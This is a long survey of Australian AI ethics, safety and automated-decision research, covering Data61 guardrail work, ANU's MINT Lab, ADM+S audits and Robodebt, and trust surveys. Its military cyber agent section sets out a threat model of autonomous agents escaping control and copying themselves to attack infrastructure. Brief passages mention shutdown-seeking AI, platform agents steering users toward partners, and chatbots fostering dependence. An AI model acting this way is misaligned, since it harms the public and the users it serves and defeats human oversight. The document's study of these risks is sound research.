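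The framework has three parts. The first is a shared vocabulary, because AI researchers, software engineers and policymakers use words such as "evaluation" and "testing" differently. The second sets out what to evaluate in each component and in the system as a whole. For general-purpose AI, this includes looking for dangerous abilities developers did not intend. The third assigns evaluations to stages of development and to the organisations involved, from the company that builds the model to the business that deploys it.

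The framework is conceptual, and Xia and Zhu did not test it on a working system. They focus on whether guardrails work in different settings, suit local needs, make sense to users and comply with standards, and deliberately leave out how effective the guardrails are. A guardrail could therefore do well on all four criteria and still miss many harmful actions.

### Testing the methods against outcomes

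The main weakness of Data61's catalogues and frameworks is the lack of evidence that systems built with them cause less harm. The group drew most of their content from published work and tested them by checking coverage, asking users for feedback or applying them to its own projects. These tests can find gaps and confusing instructions, but they cannot show which of the 63 responsible AI patterns are worth the effort.

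*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) takes a more direct approach. Its tests include 50 flight-reservation tasks in which some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The guardrails are fixed rules that reject any action that breaks the policy. In the comparison runs, the same rules only record violations, so the researchers can count how many an unprotected agent would commit. They also measure whether the guardrails stop agents from completing legitimate tasks.

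The Data61 researchers accept part of the criticism. Liu and colleagues say better measurements would help show whether their patterns work, and Shamsujjoha and colleagues planned to build their guardrails into a platform for scientific agents. In slides about the group's work, Lu lists more than 100 metrics for AI risk, along with projects on evaluating agents and joint testing with AI safety institutes.

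This was a reasonable answer in 2023, when agents were new and engineers needed to know their options. It is less persuasive now that suitable tests exist. Data61 could run a booking agent with each guardrail alone and then with all of them together. If far more harmful actions got through the combined guardrails than independent failures would produce, engineers would know that the guardrails shared a weakness.

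*A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) instead criticises the group's papers and similar work for dealing with components in isolation. This seems less fair, because the agent architecture describes how the components fit together.

### The group, its partners and CSIRO's job cuts

Most of this work comes from Data61's Software Systems group, which Qinghua Lu leads. The group had roughly 40 full-time scientists and engineers in five teams, according to Lu's slides from about 2025. Liming Zhu and Jon Whittle, who became Data61's director in 2020, co-wrote many of the papers. Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xiwei Xu published a book based on this research, *Responsible AI*, in 2023. Lu and Zhu published *Engineering AI Systems* with Len Bass and Ingo Weber in 2025.

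The group's methods have reached government and business through joint projects. It worked with the industry department on two versions of Australia's voluntary AI safety standard, and Zhu has contributed to Standards Australia's work on trustworthy AI. Its industry partners include the bank Westpac and Alphinity, an investment firm that took part in the question bank's second trial. Lu also lists contributions to working groups at the OECD and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

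In December 2025 CSIRO (2025) described newer work with the Audit Office of New South Wales on AI tools for government auditors. CSIRO had also worked with the National AI Centre, a federal body that promotes the use of AI, to reduce its advice for organisations new to AI to six essential practices. A small business can use these much more easily than a bank of 245 questions, though they leave more to the reader's judgement.

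CSIRO had announced a month earlier that it would cut 300 to 350 research jobs. It planned the heaviest cuts in environmental and health research, so Data61 was not the main target. But by then the group's most senior researchers were in temporary posts, Zhu as acting director of Data61 and Lu as acting research director. Both co-wrote the main papers on all six products, from the pattern catalogue to the evaluation framework, so losing either could affect the research more than losing several junior posts.

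## Moral and political philosophy of AI at ANU, 2019 to 2026

Philosophers at ANU asked who has the right to decide which values an AI system follows, while Data61's engineers started from principles that the government had already adopted. Seth Lazar led the ANU work, first in a large university project and then in the MINT Lab. The early papers were political philosophy about targeted advertising, social media and automated decisions. From 2023 the group turned to AI agents and catastrophic risk.

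### Humanising Machine Intelligence

ANU formally established the Humanising Machine Intelligence project in 2019 and launched it publicly that August. ANU promised it more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years, over six times the funding of the average Discovery Project. A year later it had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three doctoral students, according to ANU (2020). The investigators came from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law.

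ANU announced that the project would design AI around "Australian values". Lazar explained that Australians disagree about morality, so the phrase did not refer to one shared set of values. He said they settle their disagreements through elections, public debate and press scrutiny, and he wanted the values in AI systems to have the same democratic backing.

The project had four themes: the use of AI to exercise power, the personalisation of news and advertising, moral decision-making by autonomous systems, and the effects of AI on the people who use it. The third theme was closest to alignment. Planning and reinforcement learning deal with long series of risky choices, but the team observed that moral philosophy had no comparable theory. The fourth included the question of whether people lose moral skill when machines make moral decisions for them.

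The guaranteed funding ran out in 2022, but the project seems to have wound down gradually. In 2023 it was still offering small grants with ANU's School of Computing, as ANU's *Computing for Social Good Seed Research Grant* shows, and one of them ran until December 2024. Lazar had opened the MINT Lab in April 2022. Its early funding included his $1 million ARC fellowship and $495,000 from the ARC for a study of AI in insurance. The insurer IAG added $350,000 to the study and ANU added $100,000, according to MINT Lab.

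### Influence, power and prediction

In 2021 Claire Benn and Lazar published *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, about systems that use personal data to target adverts, recommendations and other attempts to change behaviour. Critics usually object that such systems invade privacy, exploit people or manipulate them. These objections can look weak in a single case. A shopper may have agreed to share their data, and one advert for running shoes hardly overrides their free will.

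Benn and Lazar argued that the objections are stronger when they concern the whole system. If a political campaign's targeted messages lowered each person's chance of voting by a tenth of a percentage point, nobody could identify a particular voter whom the campaign had manipulated, but in an electorate of ten million, about 10,000 fewer people would vote. Similarly, a company can use data from people who resemble someone to infer things about that person, even if they have shared nothing themselves. Benn and Lazar concluded that the real problem is legitimacy, because a few organisations can now shape how a whole society behaves.

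Lazar then asked what would make such power acceptable. He did not want to abolish it, since somebody has to decide how a search engine ranks pages. On his account, as Johns Hopkins University summarises it, algorithmic power can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. A video platform that hides false claims about where to vote has a good aim, but it fails the procedural test if it applies the rule secretly and allows no appeal. Even if the procedure were fair, one could ask why a private company should have the authority to regulate speech about an election.

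Lazar's account also gives the powerful a duty to explain themselves, because citizens cannot judge whether a platform meets the three conditions without knowing how it makes decisions. The powerful owe this explanation to the political community, which may need to know how the system works in general. In 2025 Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, a lab affiliate, challenged the common view that each individual has a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Both positions could be right, because a platform might explain its rules publicly without explaining every decision.

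The condition about authority is the hardest to apply. A platform may serve people in a hundred countries, no single country has authority over all its users, and some governments would use control of the platform to silence critics. Lazar's theory helps identify what is missing from a company's claim to govern speech, but it does not provide an institution that could govern speech properly.

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model's unequal performance across groups can itself be a ground for moral criticism, however its predictions are used. Suppose a hospital's model predicts missed appointments with 95 per cent accuracy for most patients but only 80 per cent for patients from a disadvantaged minority. One view is that this becomes unjust only if the hospital acts on the predictions, for example by giving the minority worse appointment times.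 On Lazar and Stone's account, the difference in accuracy can be open to criticism even if the hospital never does so.

The disagreement is about whether a prediction can wrong someone without harming them. Lazar and Stone compare the problem to the idea that a person can wrong another simply by holding a certain belief about them. Someone who rejects that idea will probably reject their view too. In practice the two views often lead to the same advice, because engineers rarely know every way others will use a model and so have reason to fix the accuracy gap early.

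### From platforms to frontier AI

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments and companies put much more money into AI safety. In July 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in the journal *Science*. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, arguing that technical research alone could not make AI safe because harm also depends on who builds a system, what they gain from it and who can hold them to account.

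Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that aligning a model by training it to refuse harmful requests protects against accidents but does little against a determined attacker. If one chatbot refuses to write scam emails, a criminal can use another, but better email filters would help whichever model the criminal chose.

MINT Lab used the term "sociotechnical AI safety" more narrowly when it received US$480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describing it as combining several disciplines with technical research on the direct risks from AI systems that operate without immediate human supervision. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave US$1 million for research on language model agents and society. A US$50,000 grant paid for work on a "moral conscience" for AI agents from April 2024.

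In 2023 Lazar co-wrote an essay questioning whether preventing extinction from AI should be an urgent priority. But in early 2024 he lectured in Europe and the United States on what, if anything, people should do about catastrophic AI risk, and in March the lab held a workshop at ANU on how AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Two philosophers among the lab's alumni have also written on related topics, Pamela Robinson on shutdown-seeking AI and J. Dimitri Gallow on instrumental divergence.

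In *Frontier AI Ethics*, published that February, Lazar criticised researchers who saw nothing new in language models and those who looked past them to a distant superintelligence. He asked how agents built on these models would affect society over the next five to ten years. They might act as companions, as "attention guardians" that choose what their users see online, or as "universal intermediaries" through which people deal with every other digital service. Whoever controlled such an intermediary could observe and steer much of a person's life.

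*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Lazar, argues for AI agents that answer to their users and can take their users' business elsewhere. It calls these "agent advocates". "Platform agents", by contrast, belong to companies that already dominate search, shopping or communication. Asked to find a hotel, a platform agent might favour the company's partners and record the user's preferences for advertisers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar call for public access to computing power and capable models that platforms do not own, open standards that let agents work together safely, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

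The proposal would limit corporate power, but it creates a safety problem. A loyal advocate could also help a user who wants to defraud someone, and a company that does not control the agent has fewer ways to stop it. Open safety standards could reduce the risk. So could an agent that recognises when it should refuse, which is one reason the lab's research on moral competence matters to its political philosophy.

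### Military cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) is the lab's most direct work on catastrophe. Tim Dubber, a doctoral student, led the project, and Lazar's ARC fellowship helped fund it. The paper is about AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations without human direction. It defines a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale.

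Dubber and Lazar argue that two groups of researchers have missed this danger. AI safety researchers have mostly described loss of control vaguely, as something a future superintelligence might cause. Military ethicists have concentrated on physical weapons such as armed drones. A drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, so its escape resembles an industrial accident. Software needs neither and can copy itself to other computers.

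They also think governments have strong reasons to build such agents. States already pressure one another by threatening cyberattacks on electricity, fuel and water. An agent that could retaliate after an attack had destroyed its government might also serve as a deterrent, especially for countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. These incentives could lead a state to deploy an agent before testing it fully. If the state then lost control, the agent would already be designed to attack the services that keep people alive.

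The case is stronger on motive than on probability. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent, and in 2025 they considered reliable independent planning the weakest part of the technology. They expected the remaining difficulty to lie mainly in combining existing tools. Even a working agent might not cause a global disaster, since infrastructure differs from place to place and defenders can disconnect or repair it.

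They recommend that states keep such weapons from spreading, develop defences against an agent that has escaped control, and maintain non-digital backups for essential services. None of these measures depends on making the agents aligned. The backups would be worth having anyway, because they would also limit damage from ordinary cyberattacks and equipment failures.

### What tests of moral competence had left out

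Since 2024 much of the lab's work has tested whether language models can recognise and respond to moral reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated this ability. All but one asked models for moral verdicts, and 75 per cent compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only a third tested whether models could weigh the morally relevant facts of a case, and 4 per cent tested whether models could recognise when they needed more information.

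Almost all the papers used short cases already stripped of irrelevant detail. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. An AI agent working in an office would receive thousands of messages, with nothing to mark the one that raises a moral problem.

They also reject the use of a single correct answer for most moral questions, because reasonable people disagree. Taking a majority vote does not solve this. For example, three people might agree that an agent should reveal a secret only if doing so would prevent serious harm and the agent has no duty to keep it:

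| | Would it prevent serious harm? | Is the agent free of any duty to keep the secret? | Should it reveal the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person B | Yes | No | No |
| Person C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for revealing the secret and still votes against revealing it. An agent trained to match the majority on all three questions would learn inconsistent answers.

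Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. None of the 69 papers tested whether a model's stated reasons were the ones that had produced its verdict. Researchers would still need a moral standard to decide which verdicts are acceptable, but they may find it easier to agree on what is clearly unreasonable than on one right answer.

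### Comparing models with people

The five measures on which *Discerning What Matters* compared models with people cover several of these abilities. Kilov and colleagues asked for the relevant features of a case, their weights, the reasons they mattered, a conclusion and any missing information. The team turned the judges' choices between pairs of answers into a score, $\beta$, for each system on each task. The chance that the judges prefer system $i$ to system $j$ is

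$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

The team set the score of people without philosophical training at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the published cases, so judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. Converting the other scores in the same way gives:

| Model | Preferred to the human answer: published cases | Preferred to the human answer: new, noisier cases |
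|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the new cases, Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than people at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information. The team also recruited 12 professional philosophers for the second experiment and used answers from nine of them. To the team's surprise, the philosophers did no better than other people on any task.

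The human answers were better than typical ones. In the first experiment, the researchers chose the best of four to six human responses to each case but used each model's first response. The models' success on the published cases is therefore more impressive than it looks, and their failure on the new ones is less serious. The second experiment also differed from the first in that GPT-4o helped to rewrite the stories and most of the judges lived in Britain rather than North America. Irrelevant detail may explain the reversal, but the design cannot rule out these other causes.

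### More optimistic results, and a harder test

The lab's 2026 papers assess newer models more favourably. In the study of 1,000 generated cases, Kilov and colleagues found average similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.86 between a model's answers with and without added noise. Answers to unrelated cases scored about 0.61. A much smaller model scored close to 0.61 under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

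Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a test that marks models' essays on moral dilemmas against guides written by philosophers. Leading models had done poorly on it. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking guides instead of essays. On 100 cases, the guides from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for their essays. They suggest that the essays did not show all of the models' moral knowledge.

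However, four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, although their essays scored only 53 to 58 per cent. Writing a guide may therefore be too easy a task to distinguish strong moral reasoning from weak. A long checklist can include most of the right points without showing which should decide the case. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a guide shows knowledge, while an essay tests the ability to organise it into an argument.

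Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, used first-person video to get closer to real decisions. Their benchmark has 1,420 clips, of which people annotated 190 and a language model the rest. In one clip, somebody is mowing a lawn. The tested model has to list what it can see, suggest reasonable next actions and link each action to facts and reasons. Its score combines the quality of its actions, facts and links:

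$$R=(Q_A\times Q_F\times Q_S)^{1/3}$$

A model that scores 0.8 for actions and facts but 0.2 for links gets 0.50, less than the ordinary average of 0.60. Li and colleagues tested 12 models, which often found plausible actions and relevant facts but had trouble connecting an action to the right reasons.

Bad reasoning lowers the overall score only modestly. When the team replaced the reasons in correct annotations with wrong ones, the annotations still scored 0.83 overall. Li and colleagues also report the three parts of the score separately, and the score for links fell as it should. The separate scores are therefore a better guide to whether a model acted for the right reasons.

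None of these studies shows that a model will act well when nobody has asked it a moral question. MINT Lab acknowledges this gap between "knowing" and "doing". It plans to devote 70 per cent of its effort to normative competence, including possible simulations in which several agents have to cooperate. It has assigned 20 per cent to the governance of agents and 10 per cent to political philosophy for a world with far more powerful AI.

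### Agreement as a target for alignment

Even a morally competent agent has to act for people who want different things. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that such an agent should aim for what the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. The idea of fair agreement comes from contractualism, a philosophical tradition. "Resource rational" means that the agent also considers how much time and computing power to spend finding such an agreement. The authors include Lazar, two other ANU researchers, and colleagues at Google DeepMind and American universities.

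The agent can choose between several methods. The most expensive is to bring people together to negotiate. A cheaper one is to simulate their negotiation using what the agent knows about them, and the cheapest is to follow a rule that people have already accepted. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method $m$ that gives the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

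Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with having no agreement, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, which is needed because the agent is unsure what people want. The formula multiplies the gains, an approach that comes from the mathematician John Nash. This favours balanced results, because gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

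Suppose an AI agent manages a car that two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share, and both want it on Saturday. The house rule is that whoever books first gets the car. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Method | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| Ask them both | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

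The agent should simulate a negotiation, which might lead it to give Ana the morning and Ben the afternoon. If the trip mattered half as much to each of them, the products would fall to 2.5, 4 and 5, and following the rule would be best. The agent therefore saves its effort for higher-stakes decisions. Levine and colleagues also report an experiment in which a simple prompt encouraged a language model to make this kind of trade-off.

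A technical weakness of the formula is that subtracting a cost makes the result depend on the units used for each person's gains. Nash's method avoids this because doubling all of Ana's numbers doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. With the cost subtracted, doubling her numbers changes the results to 20, 29 and 32, so the agent should now ask both neighbours, although nothing about them has changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of expressing their idea, but any version that subtracts costs needs a common scale for costs and benefits.

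### Lasting moral disagreement

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), ANU's Daniel Kilov, who also co-wrote the contractualist paper, and Nick Schuster, a lab affiliate, examined three existing alignment methods: collecting moral judgements from the public, training on people's ratings of answers, and giving a model a written constitution. They concluded that none gives people who disagree with a controversial decision a good reason to accept it.

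A person could have reason to accept an AI system's decision either because the system is likely to be right or because it reached the decision through a process with a legitimate claim to settle the matter. A hospital system that advises on assisted dying might rely on ratings from thousands of strangers. Those ratings are weak evidence about the moral truth. The strangers also had no authority to decide for the hospital's patients, who never voted for them or for the company that collected the ratings.

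Contractualism seems to answer this objection by making agreement the goal, but the methods that use fewer resources only simulate agreement. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone as a real one does. If the agent only simulates a negotiation and Ben dislikes the result, he can object that he never agreed to it, and also that the agent misjudged what he wanted.

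Levine and colleagues recommend real negotiation for new decisions that affect several groups and need a definite agreement. This limits the problem, but people still have to decide who takes part and what happens if they cannot agree. A good simulation is probably enough for a shared car, but assisted dying again raises the political questions from the project's first phase, because somebody needs the authority to make the final decision.

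### The move to Johns Hopkins and what remains in Canberra

Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* is evidence against the lab's date of January 2025 for the move, and most other sources point to the second half of 2026. The mid-2025 papers on military cyber agents and moral competence give the lab's address as ANU. The Carnegie Endowment's profile of Lazar mentions a visiting post at Google DeepMind that began in June 2025, and still lists ANU as the only university where he holds a chair.

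Pearson (2026), in *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*, invited ANU philosophers to a talk by Lazar, and a colleague added that it would be a farewell after his 15 years at the school. Two weeks later, Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026) announced that he had accepted the Johns Hopkins post and would start in the northern autumn. The January 2025 date may refer to an early agreement or be a mistake. MINT Lab says Lazar is also still a professor of philosophy at ANU, but Johns Hopkins describes his ANU post in the past tense.

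Some of the lab's staff have stayed in Canberra. The June 2026 video study lists the lab as part of Johns Hopkins but gives ANU addresses for its manager, Kilov, and its research engineer, Secil Yanik Guyot. Both also worked on the study of 1,000 moral cases, so ANU still has people with experience running these tests, though the lab's director now works in Washington.

A separate ANU project in philosophy and neuroscience compares human and artificial intelligence, aiming to help people judge when to trust AI. The Australian Research Council's *Finding equivalence between natural and artificial intelligences* (2023) records a grant of $435,598 for the project, which ends on 31 December 2026.

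## Social research on automated decisions and public trust, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, social researchers in Australia have examined how platforms and governments use algorithmic power, mostly through ADM+S, the ARC centre that studies automated decision-making. A separate group led by Nicole Gillespie, first at the University of Queensland and then at the University of Melbourne, has surveyed how much people trust AI.

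### Robodebt

Australia's best-known failure of automated decision-making, the federal scheme popularly known as "Robodebt", did not use AI. It was set up to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA.

The scheme compared welfare records with tax returns. Tax returns show annual income, but welfare entitlements depend on fortnightly earnings, so the scheme divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If they had reported less while receiving welfare, the scheme counted the difference as undeclared income, which could produce a debt.

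Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student payment. With invented figures, the calculation for someone in her position looks like this:

| | July to December (working) | January to June (studying) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income reported to the welfare agency | Not on welfare | $0 |
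| Income assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $400 a fortnight, the averaged figure implies that the student should have received $300 less in each of 13 fortnights. The scheme therefore demands $3,900, although the student owes nothing. The tax return and the student's reports were both accurate, and the error came entirely from assuming that the student earned the same amount every fortnight.

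Averaging works only for people whose income is steady all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at ANU, analysed welfare records for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. He wrote on Austaxpolicy that, among people with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on unemployment benefits or Austudy had stable incomes over the year. Many people also received welfare for only part of the year, as Amato did.

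Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government admitted that the scheme was unlawful. In a class action settlement the next year, it agreed to repay about 400,000 people more than $751 million and pay them $112 million in compensation, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

### The centre

The government announced ADM+S in October 2019, a month before it stopped raising Robodebt debts solely from averaged income. Robodebt gave researchers an example of a simple formula doing great harm, but it was therefore not what led to the centre's creation. Social services became one of the centre's four focus areas, along with health, transport, and news and media. The University of Queensland's *Current research projects* lists a classification of decision-making machines and a project on making automated decisions in social services fair and explainable.

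UNSW (2019) reported that the centre's budget was $71.1 million, including $31.8 million from the federal government over seven years. Universities and other partners supplied the rest. The total is far more than any alignment group described so far has received. ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* lists 230 members at eight universities: RMIT, Queensland University of Technology (QUT), Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and UNSW. The members include lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists, economists, designers and computer scientists.

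Four research programs, on data, machines, institutions and people, study how automated decisions work and whom they affect. Finding the fault in Robodebt required knowledge of welfare law and of how casual workers earn their money, because an engineer checking the software would have found that it correctly divided annual income by 26.

### What a search engine shows different people

Outsiders cannot easily study a platform that shows each user something different, so ADM+S has asked volunteers to install browser plugins that copy what the platform shows them and send it to researchers, a method known as data donation.

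The Australian Search Experience, which began in July 2021, tested the "filter bubble" idea, the fear that search engines tailor results so closely to each user that people with different views no longer see the same facts. Its plugin regularly searched Google and YouTube for preset terms, such as politicians' names and "vaccine". Bruns, Angus and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* that nearly 1,000 people donated almost 42 million individual results over ten months. ADM+S's *The Australian Search Experience* gives a much higher total of over 350 million results, from more than 1,000 people in 12 months.

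To compare two people's results, the team turned each ranked list into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores that web page $i$ receives for its position in the two lists. The similarity is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For example, suppose the top three results score 3, 2 and 1 points. If two people see the same three pages with the second and third swapped, the similarity is 13/14, or 0.93. If their top results differ but the other two match, it is 5/14, or 0.36.

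In October 2021, search results for "Scott Morrison", then the prime minister, had an average similarity of 0.91. Similarity dropped on 15 October, when news of a press conference displaced some of the usual background pages. Across the dataset, more than two-thirds of the daily comparisons averaged above 0.90. Most of the personalisation the team found was local, such as nearby clinics for people who searched for "vaccine".

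Bruns and colleagues regard the filter bubble thesis as "thoroughly disproven". Their data are good evidence against it for generic searches, but people with different views often type different questions. They could not use the plugin to test this with controversial searches, because every search it ran also went into the volunteer's own search history. ADM+S's *The Australian Search Experience 2.0* raises the possibility that search engines still contribute to partisanship.

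The second phase, which began in 2024, therefore replaces volunteers with computers that have invented browsing histories. The computers search for differently worded questions on the same topic, such as "are vaccines harmful?" and "how often should I get vaccinated?" At the centre's October 2026 symposium, researchers on the project described alcohol promotions in search results for adolescents and doubtful information about infant nutrition, according to ADM+S's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health* (2026).

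Google Australia is one of the centre's partner organisations, which is awkward because the centre audits Google's products. Data donation reduces this problem because the researchers do not depend on Google for their evidence.

### Collecting advertisements that disappear

The Australian Ad Observatory used the same approach for Facebook advertising. Facebook shows an advertisement only to the people it selects, so a regulator may never see one that breaks the law. From October 2021, volunteers' browsers copied the advertisements in their news feeds and Facebook's explanation of why each person saw them. Software then extracted text and identified logos from the images.

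By March 2023 the project had 2,012 participants, according to Angus, Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report*. In the year to December 2022 it recorded 728,925 sightings of 279,450 different advertisements. The main case studies looked for advertising that the law restricts or that may mislead people:

- **Politics.** Before the 2022 federal election, the logo software found an advertisement that showed several parties' logos but did not properly disclose who was behind it. Journalists at the ABC traced it to a One Nation candidate. The party withdrew its endorsement, and the electoral commission investigated.
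- **Gambling.** The project caught four advertisements for Bitstarz, an offshore casino that cannot legally operate or advertise in Australia. They included Australian flags and seemed to target Australians.
- **Environmental claims.** A keyword search, followed by manual checking of the biggest advertisers, found 8,963 advertisements with "green" claims. These included harmless ones from government agencies and charities, so the figure does not measure how many were misleading.
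- **Alcohol.** The team matched the collection against 263 producers and retailers and found 2,624 different advertisements.

The evidence is strongest for claims that a single example can prove. Four casino advertisements prove that Facebook let some through, even if the volunteers were unrepresentative. Estimates of how common such advertisements are, or whom they target, are much weaker. Many volunteers joined after ABC coverage, and the sample was more educated and more left-leaning than the population. One person supplied 25,788 sightings. The plugin also worked only in desktop browsers, which younger people use less for social media.

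Facebook made the work harder by disguising the code that marks a post as advertising, a technique it uses against ad blockers. The auditors had to keep rewriting their tool so that it would work on Facebook. About a third of the volunteers could never donate anything, and changes to the site left gaps in the data in September and October 2022. A second phase captures advertisements on phones, and Bruns (2025) describes how it was used to study the 2025 federal election.

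### Generative AI and the end of the grant

The centre has so far produced more policy advice than measurement on generative AI. It has begun to map who uses the technology in Australia, and its 2025 annual report initially finds that uptake mostly follows existing social and economic inequalities and may deepen some of them. In 2026 its members published a study of how Victorian government agencies buy AI and made a submission to a parliamentary committee on AI, both listed by ADM+S.

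Another concern is how chatbots affect people over time. In October 2026 the government introduced a bill that would give technology companies a "digital duty of care". In an article that ADM+S republished, Henry Fraser of QUT and Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney welcomed the bill but found a gap in it. They cite a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, in which 78 per cent had used a chatbot. Of those users, 54 per cent (about 42 per cent of all the children surveyed) had done so for personal or social reasons.

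The bill covers seriously harmful material and, for children, harmful design features. Fraser and Ciriello point out that a conversation can become harmful without any prohibited content, for example by gradually making someone dependent on the chatbot. They want companies to test how conversations develop, which would bring the law closer to how safety researchers evaluate models.

ADM+S's funding ends in 2027, and the Centre of Excellence scheme that supports it is set to close (Carbon Centre, 2026). ADM+S does not appear to have announced a successor. Some of its researchers, including Anthony McCosker and Kath Albury of Swinburne, will continue in a new ARC training centre for AI governance, oversight and assurance. The training centre has five years of funding to develop tools for testing AI and to train specialists for fields such as defence, health and finance. This work is closer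 to Data61's responsible AI engineering than to the study of how automation affects society.

### Whether people trust AI

Gillespie's first international study surveyed more than 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and Britain. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 72 per cent did not trust AI. Many did not know when they were using it. Although 76 per cent used social media, 59 per cent were unaware that it uses AI.

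The group surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest survey, in which 48,340 people each answered online questions about one randomly chosen type of AI: generative AI, AI for health care, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. *The Australian Story* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives the Australian results.

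| | All 47 countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% | 36% |
| Accept its use | 72% | 65% | 84% | 49% |
| Use it regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% | 50% |
| Have had some AI training | 39% | 32% | 50% | 24% |

Only 30 per cent of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Across all countries, 70 per cent wanted regulation and 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. In Australia, 77 per cent thought regulation necessary and 30 per cent thought current safeguards adequate. But 90 per cent of Australians did not know of any law or policy on AI, so their answers about its adequacy reflect general unease more than the law itself.

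People also rely on AI more than their stated distrust suggests. Among Australian employees, 57 per cent had used AI output without checking its accuracy and 59 per cent had made mistakes at work because of AI. Low trust may be a sensible response to an unreliable system. As in the military experiments on calibrated trust, safety depends on whether people trust the right advice, which a survey of general attitudes cannot measure.

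KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, helped fund the research. The researchers say they worked independently, but the studies' recommendations, such as more training and better AI governance, match services that consulting firms offer.

### Are these harms the business of AI safety?

ADM+S members have taken part in the Australian debate about AI safety, and the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall helped organise the Australian AI Safety Forum (Nickels, 2024, *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*). Researchers abroad disagree about whether work like the centre's should be the field's main concern.

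In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that AI's harms are already here, that people and companies cause them, and that speculation about future machines is a distraction. One advantage of studying present harms is that researchers can count the victims and check whether a remedy worked, which they cannot do for a safeguard meant to control a future superintelligence.

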